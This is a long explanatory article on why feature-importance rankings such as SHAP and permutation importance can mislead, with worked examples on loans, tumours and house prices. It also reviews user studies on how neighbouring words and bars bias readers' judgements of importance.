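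Stability matters more for conclusions that go beyond one model. If a medical researcher reports that a tumour's perimeter is its most important measurement, readers will take this as a claim about tumours, and they could reasonably object if area came first with another seed. A lender that regularly retrains its model also needs some stability. In a simulation by Caraker and colleagues, 43.2% of refused applicants got a different main reason depending on which of 25 models the lender used.

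### Averaging over retrained models

Caraker and colleagues recommend training the model many times with different seeds, calculating the global SHAP scores for each version and averaging them. The deployed model and its predictions stay the same.

Averaging feature scores across training runs can produce a ranking that is wrong for every model included. Suppose half of the lender's runs produce 2x₁ + 1.5x₃ and the other half 2x₂ + 1.5x₃. The income columns, x₁ and x₂, then have an average score of 1 each, while credit history, x₃, has an average of 1.5. Credit history therefore ranks first, although it came second in every run.

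When two features really do differ in importance, the researchers estimate that the number of models needed to keep the chance of a wrong order at 5% is

2.71 × (σ ÷ Δ)²

Δ is the average difference between the two features' scores, and σ is the standard deviation of that difference from one model to another. Ordering the features reliably takes 11 models if Δ is half of σ, and 271 if it is a tenth of σ. If the features are equally important, no number of models is enough.

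In simulated data with a correlation of 0.9, averaging 25 models reduced the rate of reversals from 18.7% to 3.7%. For the perimeter and area of breast tumours, the rate fell only from 44.8% to 29.8%. It dropped to zero with 50 models, but the researchers had only 50 to choose from, so each average probably used the same models. Their formula puts the number needed at about 120.

Training 25 models can take 25 times as much compute as training one, and the average doesn't describe the deployed model. For tasks like debugging that model, Caraker and colleagues suggest also showing its own SHAP values, with a warning that their order is unstable.

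### Reporting ties

Two features' average importance scores are rarely exactly equal, so an analyst needs a rule for declaring a tie. Caraker and colleagues divide the average difference between the two features' scores by its standard error and report a tie if the result is below 1.96.

The rank intervals can serve the same purpose. Neuhof and Benjamini trained random forests on different samples of the COMPAS data and used each model's permutation scores as one row of their table. The intervals then reflected the uncertainty from training, and some ranks remained uncertain with only 10 models.

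Ties make a ranking incomplete. A laboratory that can afford only one test has to choose between tied genes without help from the ranking. A tie may also occur only because the analyst used too few cases or models. More data would then separate the features, but it can't separate the lender's two income columns. A chart that reports ties should therefore include the number of cases and models used.

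### Grouping or removing correlated features

An analyst can also give a group of correlated features a single score. The two income columns together have a score of 2 under all the lender's formulas, including 10x₁ − 8x₂ + 1.5x₃, so income always ranks above credit history. This ranking of groups is stable, complete and faithful to every formula.

To score two correlated features as a group, the program must add their SHAP values for each applicant before taking absolute values. Otherwise, values of 10 and −8 would add up to 18 instead of 2. For permutation importance, the program must shuffle both columns together, in the same order. In the model x₁ + x₂ + 1.5x₃, shuffling x₁ and x₂ together raises the squared error by 8, while shuffling them separately raises it by 2 each, for a total of 4.

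A score for a group of features doesn't show which of them the model uses. Somebody also has to decide which features belong together. Caraker and colleagues generally group features with a correlation above 0.5, but they used 0.3 for a German credit dataset. A group may also rank highly simply because it contains many features.

Another option is to delete the monthly income column and retrain the model. This loses no information, because the column is an exact copy. But a tumour's area may contain some information that its perimeter doesn't, so deleting the area could make the predictions worse. Either way, the lender or hospital would be changing its model to make it easier to explain.

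### Changing how features share credit

A different importance score can also remove the conflict between the lender's formulas. The version of SHAP that uses correlations to fill in missing features gives each income column a score of 1 under all three formulas in the table, because either column can be calculated from the other. But it also gives monthly income credit in the formula 2x₁ + 1.5x₃, which doesn't use it.

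Caraker and colleagues prove that the order can still reverse when features are not exact copies, if the features have equal effects and play the same causal role. Their experiments are weaker evidence about this version of SHAP because they used software that only approximates it.

*MCIR* (Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) instead scores a feature only on the information about the model's output that it adds to the features most closely related to it. The score is this added information divided by the information that the feature and those related features together carry about the output, and it runs from 0 to 1.

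Both of the lender's income columns would score zero, since neither adds anything to the other. Credit history would rank first under all the formulas, although income has a larger effect on applicants' scores. When Sengupta and colleagues tested the method, it had its clearest advantage on data to which they had added near-copies of features. Its results on real data were mixed.

The score could help a lender find information that it doesn't need to collect twice. But each income column scores zero only because the other is there. If the lender concluded from the zeros that both were unnecessary and deleted them, it would lose all its information about income.

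## What a rank does not say about changing a feature

Suppose the lender's chart names its score and its reference, and ranks debt first by a clear margin. An applicant who was refused a loan asks what would happen if they paid off some of their debt. The rank shows only that debt matters to the lender's scores. To answer the applicant, someone has to know which way debt moves the score, and whether this applicant's score moves the same way as everyone else's.

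### Direction and shape

The lender's global list doesn't show whether increasing a feature raises or lowers the model's prediction, so readers have to guess. Most people would guess right for debt and income, but a feature like the number of accounts is harder.

A plus or minus sign beside each name would be enough for the lender, because raising a feature in a linear model always moves the score in the same direction. In other models, the direction can change over the feature's range. Suppose a model's output is (x − 5)², where x is its only feature. Electricity use depends on outdoor temperature in roughly this way, since people heat buildings in cold weather and cool them in hot weather. If the reference is five cases with x = 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, the average output is 8, and each case's SHAP value is its output minus 8.

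| x | Output | SHAP value | Change in output if x rises by 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | +8 | −12 |
| 3 | 4 | −4 | −4 |
| 5 | 0 | −8 | +4 |
| 7 | 4 | −4 | +12 |
| 9 | 16 | +8 | +20 |

Raising x lowers the output when x is below 5 and raises it when x is above 5, so no single sign would describe the effect correctly. The global score of 6.4 combines both effects. Even the signed SHAP values don't separate them, because x = 1 and x = 9 both get +8. A straight line fitted to the five cases has a slope of zero, although x completely determines the output.

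### Features that matter only together

A hallway light with a switch at each end is on when exactly one switch is up. If each switch is equally likely to be up or down, knowing the position of one switch doesn't help predict whether the light is on, but anyone who knows both positions can be certain.

For comparison, a dimmer's brightness is half the number of switches that are up. The table gives the SHAP values for switches A and B in each model.

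| Switches up | Hallway light | SHAP (A, B) | Dimmer | SHAP (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | −0.25, −0.25 | 0 | −0.25, −0.25 |
| Only A | 1 | +0.25, +0.25 | 0.5 | +0.25, −0.25 |
| Only B | 1 | +0.25, +0.25 | 0.5 | −0.25, +0.25 |
| Both | 0 | −0.25, −0.25 | 1 | +0.25, +0.25 |

The average size is 0.25 for each switch in both models, so their global charts are identical. But flipping A up always adds 0.5 to the dimmer, while it turns the hallway light on or off depending on B.

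A list has one number per feature, so every method has to assign an effect that belongs to a pair of features to the individual features. SHAP splits the effect equally between the two, while permutation importance gives all of it to each. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (Molnar, König and colleagues, 2020) includes this problem among its pitfalls. If a model predicts the hallway light perfectly from its two switches, shuffling either switch cuts the model's accuracy from 100% to 50%. The two scores add up to 100 percentage points, but shuffling both switches at once, independently of each other, lowers accuracy by only 50.

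*Feature Importance*, a post on a personal blog, extends the example to three inputs, where any two together predict no better than chance. Shuffling any one input still cuts a perfect model's accuracy to 50%, so all three get the same high score. Someone who used that ranking to choose one feature to collect would learn nothing from it.

### What interaction scores add and cost

An interaction score measures the joint effect of two features in a case after removing their individual contributions, as *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026) describes it. The version in *TN-SHAP-G* (2026) is

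$$\phi_{ij}=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i,j\}}\frac{|S|!\,(p-|S|-2)!}{(p-1)!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i,j\})-v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S\cup\{j\})+v(S)\bigr]$$

where F, S, p and v mean the same as in the SHAP formula. With only two features, S is always empty and the weight is 1. When only A is up, the scores are

- hallway light: 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.5 = +0.5
- dimmer: 0.5 − 0.75 − 0.25 + 0.5 = 0

The interaction score therefore separates two models that had the same ranking.

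A negative interaction score doesn't always mean that two features are redundant. *TN-SHAP-G* interprets a positive score as synergy and a negative one as redundancy, but when both switches are up, the hallway light's score is 0 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.5 = −0.5, and neither switch is redundant. The minus sign means only that the output is lower than the switches' separate effects would suggest. If v measured accuracy instead of output, the score would be +0.5, which would correctly indicate synergy.

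Scores for pairs have the same weakness as scores for single features. In the three-input version, no pair predicts anything without the third input, but each pair scores 0.25 when the output is 1 because the three-way effect is divided among the pairs.

Scoring every group would avoid this, but 100 features form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three, which is more than a reader can easily take in. An exact calculation also needs the value of v for every possible set of features, or about a million sets with 20 features. In practice, programs estimate the scores from a sample of sets. Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, fit decision trees to such a sample and calculate the trees' interactions exactly. They correct for the difference between the trees and the original model where this helps. Their method had lower errors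 than the previous best estimators across 54 datasets, but the correction becomes less reliable as the groups get larger, and they recommend it mainly for models with fewer than 30 features.

### Present contribution and potential

A SHAP value shows how far a feature has already moved a prediction from the reference. An applicant who wants a better score needs to know how far the feature could still move it. Främling proposes two measures for this. The first is

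contextual importance = (highest − lowest output when only this feature varies) ÷ (highest − lowest output when all features vary)

The second, contextual utility, is the 0-to-1 scale on which his reference value is 0.5. It shows where the actual output falls between the lowest and highest outputs that changing the feature alone can produce.

He tests contextual importance and utility on the model 0.4x₁ + 0.3x₂ + 0.2x₃ + 0.1x₄, where each feature runs from 0 to 1, and explains a case where all four equal 0.5. Varying x₁ alone moves the output between 0.3 and 0.7, while the model's full output range is 0 to 1. The contextual importance of x₁ is therefore 0.4 ÷ 1 = 0.4, and its utility is (0.5 − 0.3) ÷ 0.4 = 0.5.

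| Feature | Contextual importance | Contextual utility | SHAP value | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ = 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.004 | −0.003 |

The exact SHAP value is zero, because x₁ equals its average. The 0.004 is sampling error, and Främling reports that even its sign changed from run to run. x₁ currently contributes nothing, but it has more potential than any other feature. Raising it to 1 would add 0.4 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.2 to the output.

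We can apply the same measures to our loan applicant, who scored 48 and needs 60. As before, income and debt range from 0 to 10 and history from 0 to 40.

| Feature | Contextual importance | Contextual utility | Most it could add | Value needed to reach 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (4) | 0.22 | 0.40 | 12 | 10 |
| Debt (4) | 0.33 | 0.60 | 12 | 0 |
| History (2) | 0.44 | 0.05 | 38 | 14 |

Credit history has the most potential, but the applicant would have to wait twelve years to use it. Repaying 16,000 or getting a raise from 40,000 to 100,000 would have the same effect. Neither measure reflects how hard a change is to make.

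Importance and utility scores can also miss which way a feature has to change and what happens when features change together. In the (x − 5)² model, x = 1 and x = 9 have the same importance and utility, but to lower the output, x has to rise from 1 and fall from 9. If a lender approved only people who met two conditions, an applicant who met neither would get zero importance for both, because changing one alone would not change the decision. Främling's definitions allow for groups of features, but his experiments cover only single features.

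When several features change together, someone may want to know how much of the improvement each one produced. Belahcen and Mussard (2026), in *Aumann-SHAP*, give the example of a loan applicant who opens a checking account and clears a poor credit history. The usual method splits the joint effect equally, while theirs divides the move into small steps and credits each feature for the steps where it raises the output. Suppose the joint effect is x₁² × x₂ and both features go from 0 to 1. The equal split gives each feature 1/2, but as the steps get smaller, their method's split approaches 2/3 for x₁ and 1/3 for x₂.

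On a dataset of German credit applicants, a new way of splitting the total among the features changed the ranking in 12.3% of cases. The old and new splits add up to the same total, but the new one assumes, in the limit, that all the features change at the same pace. An applicant who opens an account this week and clears a bad credit history next year would not fit that assumption.

### Changing the prediction and changing the world

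All of these importance scores describe what happens to the model's output. Changing a feature may improve the output for a loan applicant without changing the applicant's actual chance of repaying.

*Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* (König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup, 2022) uses the example of a hospital that predicts which visitors have Covid. Infection causes symptoms, so symptoms are useful for prediction. A visitor who takes cough drops may lower their predicted risk without being any less infected.

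Suppose 100 of 1,000 visitors are infected, and 80 of those 100 have a cough, compared with 90 of the other 900. A model that uses only coughing predicts a risk of 80/170, or 47%, for people who cough and 20/830, or 2.4%, for people who don't. If cough drops stopped all the coughing, the model would predict 2.4% for everyone, or about 24 infections in total, but 100 visitors would still be infected.

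Any ranking for this model correctly puts coughing first. A visitor who wants to contest being turned away needs to know that the model relied on their cough. But the ranking doesn't show how to prevent infection. König and colleagues distinguish between acceptance, where the decision changes, and improvement, where the underlying condition changes. They argue that advice on how to get a better decision should aim for improvement.

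Most methods for generating such advice aim only to change the prediction, according to *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues, 2026). The paper gives the example of an applicant who opens dummy credit card accounts to raise a credit score without becoming more likely to repay. If many people do this, the model becomes less accurate, the lender retrains it and the advice stops working. Similarly, if the hospital retrained its model after everyone had taken cough drops, the new model would predict a 10% risk for every visitor.

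Features that cause an outcome don't necessarily rank above the others. Molnar and colleagues simulated five features and an outcome that only two of them caused, then fitted a linear model that accounted for 94.3% of the variation in the outcome. The coefficients were nearly equal in size, from 0.323 to 0.342, and the largest belonged to a feature that wasn't a cause.

Features can also affect one another. Our applicant's debt is measured as a share of their income, so a raise would improve both features. If they still owed 16,000, they would need an income of about 73,000 to reach a score of 60, rather than the 100,000 in the table above. The table's figure assumes that the debt ratio stays fixed as income rises, which would require the applicant to borrow more with every raise.

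In *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, an article in SHAP's own documentation, Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues warn against the "tempting" assumption that tools for explaining a model also identify which features to manipulate. Sarpong and Commey write that most attribution scores measure associations, and become causal only under assumptions that researchers rarely state and the data satisfy even less often.

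### What signed charts and dependence plots supply

The software that ranks features also draws signed bars and plots of each feature's effect, which supply much of what a bare ranking lacks. An analyst could therefore object that nobody has to rely on the ranking alone.

A signed SHAP bar shows whether a feature raised or lowered this prediction relative to the reference, but it doesn't reliably show what changing the feature would do. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves this for SHAP, Integrated Gradients and similar methods. A SHAP value depends partly on the model's outputs for reference cases that may be far from the case in question. Altering those distant outputs can give the feature any SHAP value without changing how the model responds near the case, so the value alone can't show whether raising the feature would raise the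 output.

The proof applies to flexible models such as neural networks, but the methods might still work on a particular network. Bilodeau and colleagues trained networks on five tabular and three image datasets, then used each method's scores to predict whether raising or lowering a feature, by up to 10% of its range, would give the higher output. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing in almost all the experiments. Gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but not on the images.

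Ranking features correctly by importance doesn't guarantee getting the direction of their effects right. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compares SHAP scores with measured effects for patterns of activity inside a neural network. After controls for how active the patterns were, local scores still matched the direction of the effects better than global scores did, but they no longer matched importance better.

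Bilodeau and colleagues recommend changing the inputs and running the model again. Their guaranteed method can take roughly 20,000 runs to check whether a model is sensitive to small changes in ten features. But a lender who wants to know how one repayment would change one applicant's score needs only one run.

A partial dependence plot applies the same idea to a whole dataset. A program sets one feature to the same value in every case, averages the predictions and repeats this for other values. For (x − 5)², the plot is a U-shaped curve that shows both direction and shape.

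Averaging can hide an effect, however. Molnar and colleagues demonstrate this with three independent features, each spread evenly between −1 and 1, and an outcome that, apart from random noise, equals

3x₁ − 6x₂ + 12x₂ (the last term only if x₃ is at least 0)

By the formula, all three features have an average SHAP size of 1.5. The slope of x₂ is +6 in half of the cases and −6 in the other half, so its partial dependence is flat. *Peeking Inside the Black Box* (Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues, 2013) introduced individual conditional expectation (ICE) plots, which draw a separate line for each case instead of averaging.

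| Chart | What it shows about x₂ | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Global SHAP ranking | A tie with x₁ and x₃ | Direction, and the dependence on x₃ |
| Partial dependence plot | A flat line | That x₂ has any effect |
| ICE plot | Half the lines rise and half fall | Which feature makes them differ |
| Partial dependence plot of x₂ and x₃ together | The slope reverses when x₃ reaches 0 | Any interaction with a third feature |

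An ICE plot of many cases can become what *Beyond Additive Decompositions* (2026) calls a "spaghetti plot". Colouring the lines by another feature can help, but *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (2023) warns that patterns remain hard to identify when the interactions are complex. The two-feature plot is clearer if the analyst already knows which pair to plot. The H-statistic can help the analyst choose by comparing a pair's joint plot with the sum of its two single-feature plots. It is 0 for x₁ and x₂, which don't interact, and 1 for x₂ and x₃, whose whole effect is joint.

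None of these charts shows by itself whether a feature causes the outcome. Molnar and colleagues note that a partial dependence plot can be interpreted as an average causal effect if the model predicts well and the other features form a valid adjustment set. Roughly, a valid set accounts for whatever influences both the feature and the outcome, and includes nothing the feature affects. No such set exists for coughing and Covid, because the infection causes the cough.

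## How neighbouring items change perceived importance

Readers can misjudge an importance score even when a chart shows it correctly, because they compare it with nearby items. Most of the evidence comes from highlighted text, in which a program colours each word of a sentence by its importance score, using deeper red for higher scores.

### Rating the importance of coloured words

Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, showed 50 crowd workers 150 sentences from English reviews, with words coloured by importance score. The participants believed the colours explained an AI's judgement of whether each sentence was positive or negative. They rated how important one word in each sentence was to the model, on a scale from 1 to 7. The researchers had assigned the importance scores at random, so a word's colour had nothing to do with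 its length or meaning.

There is no correct rating for a given shade of red, so the researchers tested whether ratings depended on anything besides the shade. In simplified form, they fitted the model

rating = f₁(score) + f₂(word length) + f₃(rank in sentence) + … + participant's tendency

Each f is a curve estimated from the data, and the last term allows for people who give everything a high rating. If people had responded only to colour, every curve except the first would have been flat. Five others were not. People gave higher ratings

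- to longer words, up to about eight letters, perhaps because a longer word has a larger coloured area
- to words in shorter sentences
- to strongly positive or negative words, which suggests that people mixed in their own opinion of what mattered
- later in the session
- to words that ranked higher among the scores in their sentence.

How important a word seems depends partly on the words around it. Suppose a word has a score of 0.5, shown as a shade of red. It ranks first if the other four words in its sentence score between 0.1 and 0.4, and last if they score between 0.6 and 0.9. Its shade is the same in both sentences, but people would tend to rate it lower in the second. One participant gave "Best" a 2 because other words had "deeper shades of red".

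These effects were small compared with that of colour, which alone could move a rating from one end of the scale to the other. Each of the other five factors moved it by less than one point.

The researchers repeated the experiment with 25 German speakers and a fact-checking task. Word length, sentence length and the order of presentation again affected ratings, but a word's rank in its sentence did not. In a third experiment, 60 people saw real scores from Integrated Gradients on English reviews, and both word length and rank affected their ratings.

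### Bars and corrected colours

The third experiment also compared three displays: the usual colours, corrected colours, and a separate bar for each word. Each participant saw 50 sentences in each format. As the researchers had predicted, the bars removed the effect of word length, because a long word's bar takes up no more space than a short word's. The effect of rank remained (p < 0.0001), although they had expected bars to remove it too, since a bar has a visible top and bottom to compare it with.

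To correct the colours, a program used the curves from the first experiment to predict which words people would overrate or underrate, then made the overrated words paler and the underrated ones deeper in colour. Because changing one word's colour can change the rank of the others, the program went through each sentence repeatedly, adjusting one word at a time.

Schuff and colleagues report that the correction stopped ratings from drifting over the session. This is weak evidence that the correction worked, because the drift was not significant with ordinary colours in that experiment either (p = 0.26). With the corrected colours, ratings also depended significantly on sentence length, sentiment and capital letters, none of which had a significant effect with ordinary colours, and word length still affected them.

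### Left and right neighbours

The same five researchers then looked at the words directly beside the rated one. *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues, 2023) analysed ratings from 100 crowd workers, who each saw 150 Wikipedia sentences and again rated one word per sentence from 1 to 7. The stated task was to decide whether a sentence was fact. Sixty-four participants saw random scores, and 36 saw SHAP values from a language model.

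The researchers distinguished neighbours that form a unit with the rated word, such as "New" and "York", from other neighbours. Two words counted as a unit if they both belonged to the same smallest phrase in the sentence's grammar and ranked in the top eighth of word pairs on a measure of how strongly the two words are associated in Wikipedia. "Ice hockey" qualifies, but "is a" does not, because it is a common pair of words but not a phrase.

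A neighbouring word can raise or lower a word's rating. Suppose "York" is pale and "New" is deep red. The effect is called assimilation if people rate "York" higher because of "New", and contrast if they rate it lower because it looks pale by comparison.

The researchers kept the earlier curves for word length and other properties and added four for neighbours. Each new curve depends on the rated word's score and how much the neighbour's score differs from it. In the table, F indicates how strongly the data support an effect.

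| Influence on the rating | Random scores | SHAP values |
|---|---|---|
| The word's own score | F = 580.89, p < 0.0001 | F = 18.85, p < 0.0001 |
| Left neighbour, same unit | F = 0.51, p = 0.038 | F = 0.00, p = 0.49 |
| Right neighbour, same unit | F = 0.00, p = 0.578 | F = 1.09, p = 0.01 |
| Left neighbour, not a unit | F = 1.50, p = 0.002 | F = 0.00, p = 0.37 |
| Right neighbour, not a unit | F = 0.47, p = 0.049 | F = 0.20, p = 0.06 |

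With random scores, a left neighbour in the same unit caused assimilation when the rated word had a middling score, between 0.25 and 0.75. Neighbours outside the unit caused contrast whether they were on the left or the right. With SHAP values, only a right neighbour in the same unit had a significant effect. It caused assimilation for words with low scores and contrast for words with middling scores.

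None of the four neighbour effects was significant in both experiments. After Holm's correction for testing four effects at once, only one effect in each experiment remains significant. With random scores, it is the effect of the left neighbour outside a unit, and with SHAP values, it is the effect of the right neighbour inside a unit. The assimilation from "New" to "York" is not significant after the correction.

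Jacovi and colleagues emphasise that, in both experiments, left and right neighbours had different effects, neighbours that formed a unit with the rated word had different effects from unrelated ones, and the effect depended on the rated word's own score. With random scores, the patterns were also similar under other definitions of a unit. The researchers suggest that the experiments' results differed because the SHAP values of adjacent words depend on each other, while random scores don't. The SHAP experiment also had fewer participants.

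Neighbouring items can change how people read a score, but these results don't show whether they will raise or lower its perceived importance in a new chart. The researchers don't give the size of the effects in rating points, though the F values suggest that a word's own colour mattered far more than its neighbours. They call the study only a "proof of existence" for English text and coloured words.

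The study also retested the earlier findings. Word length affected perceived importance with both SHAP values and random scores. A word's rank in its sentence had a significant effect with SHAP values (p = 0.002) but not with random scores (p = 0.115), so this effect appeared in three of the team's five experiments with coloured text.

### Why a neighbour might matter

Jacovi and colleagues borrow their explanation from social psychology. Förster, Liberman and Kuschel (2008), in *The Effect of Global Versus Local Processing Styles on Assimilation Versus Contrast*, proposed that attending to the whole leads people to put two things in one category, which produces assimilation, while attending to details leads people to separate them, which produces contrast. On this account, people read "New York" as a single name, so "York" seems closer in importance to "New", but they compare a word with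 an unrelated neighbour.

This explanation is a hypothesis, because neither experiment measured what people attended to. It fits the results for random scores better than those for SHAP values, where neighbours in the same unit caused both assimilation and contrast. The underlying psychology also needs support from other laboratories. According to Retraction Watch's *Yet another investigation casts doubt on Förster's findings* (2015), a University of Amsterdam report found evidence of "low veracity" in several of Förster's papers. Förster objected that the university had published the report without giving him time to prepare a response.

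Some readers also reason deliberately about what counts as a unit. One participant in the 2022 study, who was rating "it" in the phrase "took care of it", thought the word meant nothing outside the phrase. But they noticed that the spaces between the words had no colour, so they concluded that the AI was judging "it" by itself and gave the word a 7.

### From coloured text to a sorted bar chart

A ranking places features next to each other by score, whereas highlighted text keeps words in sentence order. Zhao, Qu and Sedlmair (2019), in *Neighborhood Perception in Bar Charts*, tested neighbour effects in ordinary bar charts, though not in charts of feature importance. In their main experiment, 200 people saw unsorted charts for one second each and used a slider to estimate the rank of one orange bar. The researchers surrounded the same bar with either the highest or the lowest bars in the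 data.

People ranked a bar lower when its neighbours were high, which is a contrast effect. The average difference was 1.32 points on a scale where 100 is the highest rank. In a chart of ten bars, one position is worth 10 points, so this is about an eighth of a position. The effect was clear for 13 of the 36 bars tested and reversed for two. The skewness of the data, meaning how lopsided the spread of bar heights was, mattered much more, with a score of 0.42 on a standard measure of effect size compared with 0.002 for the neighbours.

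In another experiment by Zhao and colleagues, people were more accurate when the charts were sorted. Their errors had a standard deviation of 11.4 points in sorted charts and 19.3 in randomly ordered ones. However, the researchers varied the neighbours only in unsorted charts, so we can only infer how neighbours affect perceived importance in a sorted ranking.

Contrast between neighbouring bars is probably weaker in a sorted chart, because a short bar can't end up among the tallest. Sorting also separates the words of a phrase. If "New" scores 0.40, "headquartered" 0.35 and "York" 0.10, then "York" no longer stands beside "New", and any effect of seeing the name as a whole should weaken. But sorting can put unrelated features next to each other. A reader who sees "income" directly below "debt" might think the chart is about the ratio between them.

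The effect of rank seems more likely to carry over, because it persisted when Schuff and colleagues replaced colours with bars. Their bars followed the order of the sentence, so people had to work out each word's rank, whereas a sorted chart makes it obvious. If a lender removed the top feature from its chart, the second might look more important even though its bar had not changed.

Other research on charts suggests that distance and clutter matter too. *Four Experiments on the Perception of Bar Charts* (2014) describes an earlier finding that people compare adjacent bars more accurately than widely separated ones. In a ranking, they may judge the gap between first and second place more accurately than the gap between first and eighth. *Biased Average Position Estimates in Line and Bar Graphs* (2019) found that when a chart included an irrelevant second set of bars, people's estimates of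 the first set's average shifted towards the second set. The same bias could affect charts that show two models' importance scores together, but the experiments did not use such charts.

### Choosing the units to score

If people read phrases as wholes, a program could score phrases instead of single words. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) gives the example of a negative review containing "very little positive". Some methods highlight "positive" alone, which is puzzling in an explanation of a negative prediction. The paper's own method highlights all three words. Similarly, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes explanations that link whole stretches of text, because isolated pairs of words may not make sense together.

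*CafGa* (Boyle, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) lets users choose the units. A user marks groups of words in a text that a language model has to answer a question about. The program removes different combinations of groups, asks the model for ten answers each time and records how often the model gives a particular answer. From these results it estimates a SHAP value for each group.

In one example, a model advised a customer who dislikes raw meat not to visit a restaurant that serves only steak tartare. Scores for whole sentences showed roughly where the reasons were. The user then marked shorter phrases, such as "signature and only dish", and could see that the model had used the relevant facts.

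Ten people used the tool to make explanations, and four experts compared some of these with explanations from two automatic methods. The experts chose the user-made version as most helpful 64% of the time, compared with 28% and 8% for the automatic ones. The study didn't test whether the experts understood the model correctly or whether grouping reduces the effects of neighbours. Participants without machine-learning experience rated the tool only 3.0 out of 7 for ease of use.

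The choice of groups can also change the ranking. Suppose a model adds up contributions of 0.3 from "since", 0.2 from "New" and 0.2 from "York". "Since" ranks first when words are scored separately, but "New York" scores 0.4 as a unit and ranks above it. A user could keep regrouping until the chart matched their expectations. To guard against this, the tool removes the highest-scoring groups in turn and plots the change in the model's answer against the percentage of words removed, so that the comparison doesn't unfairly favour large groups.

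### Charts for right-to-left languages

Charts are usually laid out for people who read from left to right. *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* (Zia and Malik, 2026) examined SHAP and LIME charts in Arabic, Persian, Hebrew and Urdu. The scores were correct, but Matplotlib, the library that draws the charts, put letters in the wrong order and separated letters that should join.

To measure the damage, they drew 200 feature names in each language and had text-recognition software read them. The error rate is the number of single-character corrections needed, divided by the length of the name. The last column gives the software's error rate on correctly drawn text, to show roughly how well it reads each script.

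| Language | Matplotlib 3.10.8 | Matplotlib 3.11.0 | Correctly drawn text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 0.820 | 0.011 | 0.021 |
| Persian | 0.838 | 0.010 | 0.019 |
| Hebrew | 0.842 | 0.147 | 0.236 |
| Urdu | 0.979 | 0.344 | 0.374 |

Version 3.11.0, released in June 2026, largely fixed the lettering, although users still have to supply a suitable font for Urdu. But it broke a common workaround that reverses the text before drawing it, because it now reverses the text again. This raises the error rate to between 0.815 and 0.981 without any warning.

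The layout remains a problem even when the names are legible. Feature names are to the left of the bars, so someone reading from right to left reaches the name last. Zia and Malik's software corrects the text but not this arrangement, and they tested it with text recognition instead of native readers. Jacovi and colleagues found the differences between left and right neighbours in experiments with English, where people read the left neighbour first. The effects might be reversed in Arabic or Hebrew, where people read the right neighbour first.

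## What readers wrongly conclude from accurate charts

A neighbouring word or bar can slightly change how important a feature seems. Readers can also see every score correctly and still draw a conclusion the chart doesn't support. Someone who sees debt at the top of the lender's chart may decide that repaying debt is the quickest way to get a loan, although the chart doesn't show how quickly any change would work.

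*Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations* (2025) calls information that an explanation leaves out "unspecified". To read a chart well, people have to understand what it shows and notice what it leaves unspecified.

### A question the chart cannot answer

In an online experiment published in 2024, 200 participants saw four types of explanation, including charts of feature importance. For each type, the researchers asked one question that the explanation answered and one that it couldn't. The models were transparent, meaning anyone could inspect how they worked, so the researchers didn't have to rely on a tool's approximation of a hidden model.

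For importance charts, 68% of participants answered the first question correctly. The second question was whether raising a person's body mass index (BMI) and insulin would raise the predicted risk. The correct answer was that the chart doesn't contain enough information to tell. The size of a bar doesn't show the direction of a feature's effect, so one of these features could raise the risk while the other lowered it.

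Participants who wrongly drew a conclusion were more confident than those who didn't. This is a problem because a confident reader has little reason to look for the missing information. But some of this difference in confidence may come from the question itself. People may choose "the chart doesn't say" because they are unsure, and they would then report low confidence in a correct answer.

### Misreading or background knowledge?

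Most people have heard that a high BMI is bad for health. A participant who said that raising BMI would raise the predicted risk may have treated the question as one about health and answered it sensibly, and may not have misread the chart. This is especially plausible if they assumed that a reasonable model's predictions would match medical advice.

A doctor who answers from medical knowledge instead of the chart can still be wrong about the model. If the patients with the highest BMI in the training data were already receiving treatment, the model might have learned that their risk was lower. The doctor would then miss the kind of oddity that an explanation should help to find. A clearer chart may help readers who misread it, but those who ignore it need a reason to look at it.

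The simplest control would be a group that answers the same question without seeing a chart. Suppose 70% of that group said the risk would rise, compared with 75% of those who saw the chart. The chart could then account for only about five percentage points of the error. Another group could see the same chart with BMI and insulin renamed "marker A" and "marker B", so that they couldn't use medical knowledge to answer. If they still said the risk would rise, they must have got the idea from the bars.

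Researchers could also ask participants separately what they expect to happen and whether the chart shows it. A participant who says that the risk will probably rise, but that the chart doesn't show this, has understood the chart.

### Crime rates and house prices

A larger study, *Evaluating the utility of feature importance visualizations in SHAP* (Collaris, Liang and colleagues, 2026), found the same kind of error and ran into the same difficulty. Participants saw explanations of a model that predicts house prices in Boston from 12 features, including the crime rate and the number of rooms. In one question, they had to say whether the predicted price would rise, fall or stay the same if a certain feature increased, or answer "You cannot tell".

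A SHAP value doesn't show how the prediction would respond to a change in a feature, so the 91% of participants who said the house price would rise or fall were wrong. Collaris and colleagues suspect that these participants used common sense, for example that more crime makes a house cheaper.

In this case, the direction people choose could help to show where their answer came from. Suppose the model takes 2 points off a house's price for each unit of crime, and a house has a crime rate of 1 in a city where the average is 4. If nothing else in the model depends on crime, its SHAP value is

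−2 × (1 − 4) = +6

The crime bar is positive because the house is in a safe area. Someone who takes a positive bar to mean "more of this raises the price" would say that more crime makes the house more expensive, while someone who relies on common sense would say it makes the house cheaper, which happens to be right for this model. An experimenter could choose features like this one and count the two answers to estimate how many people misread the bar.

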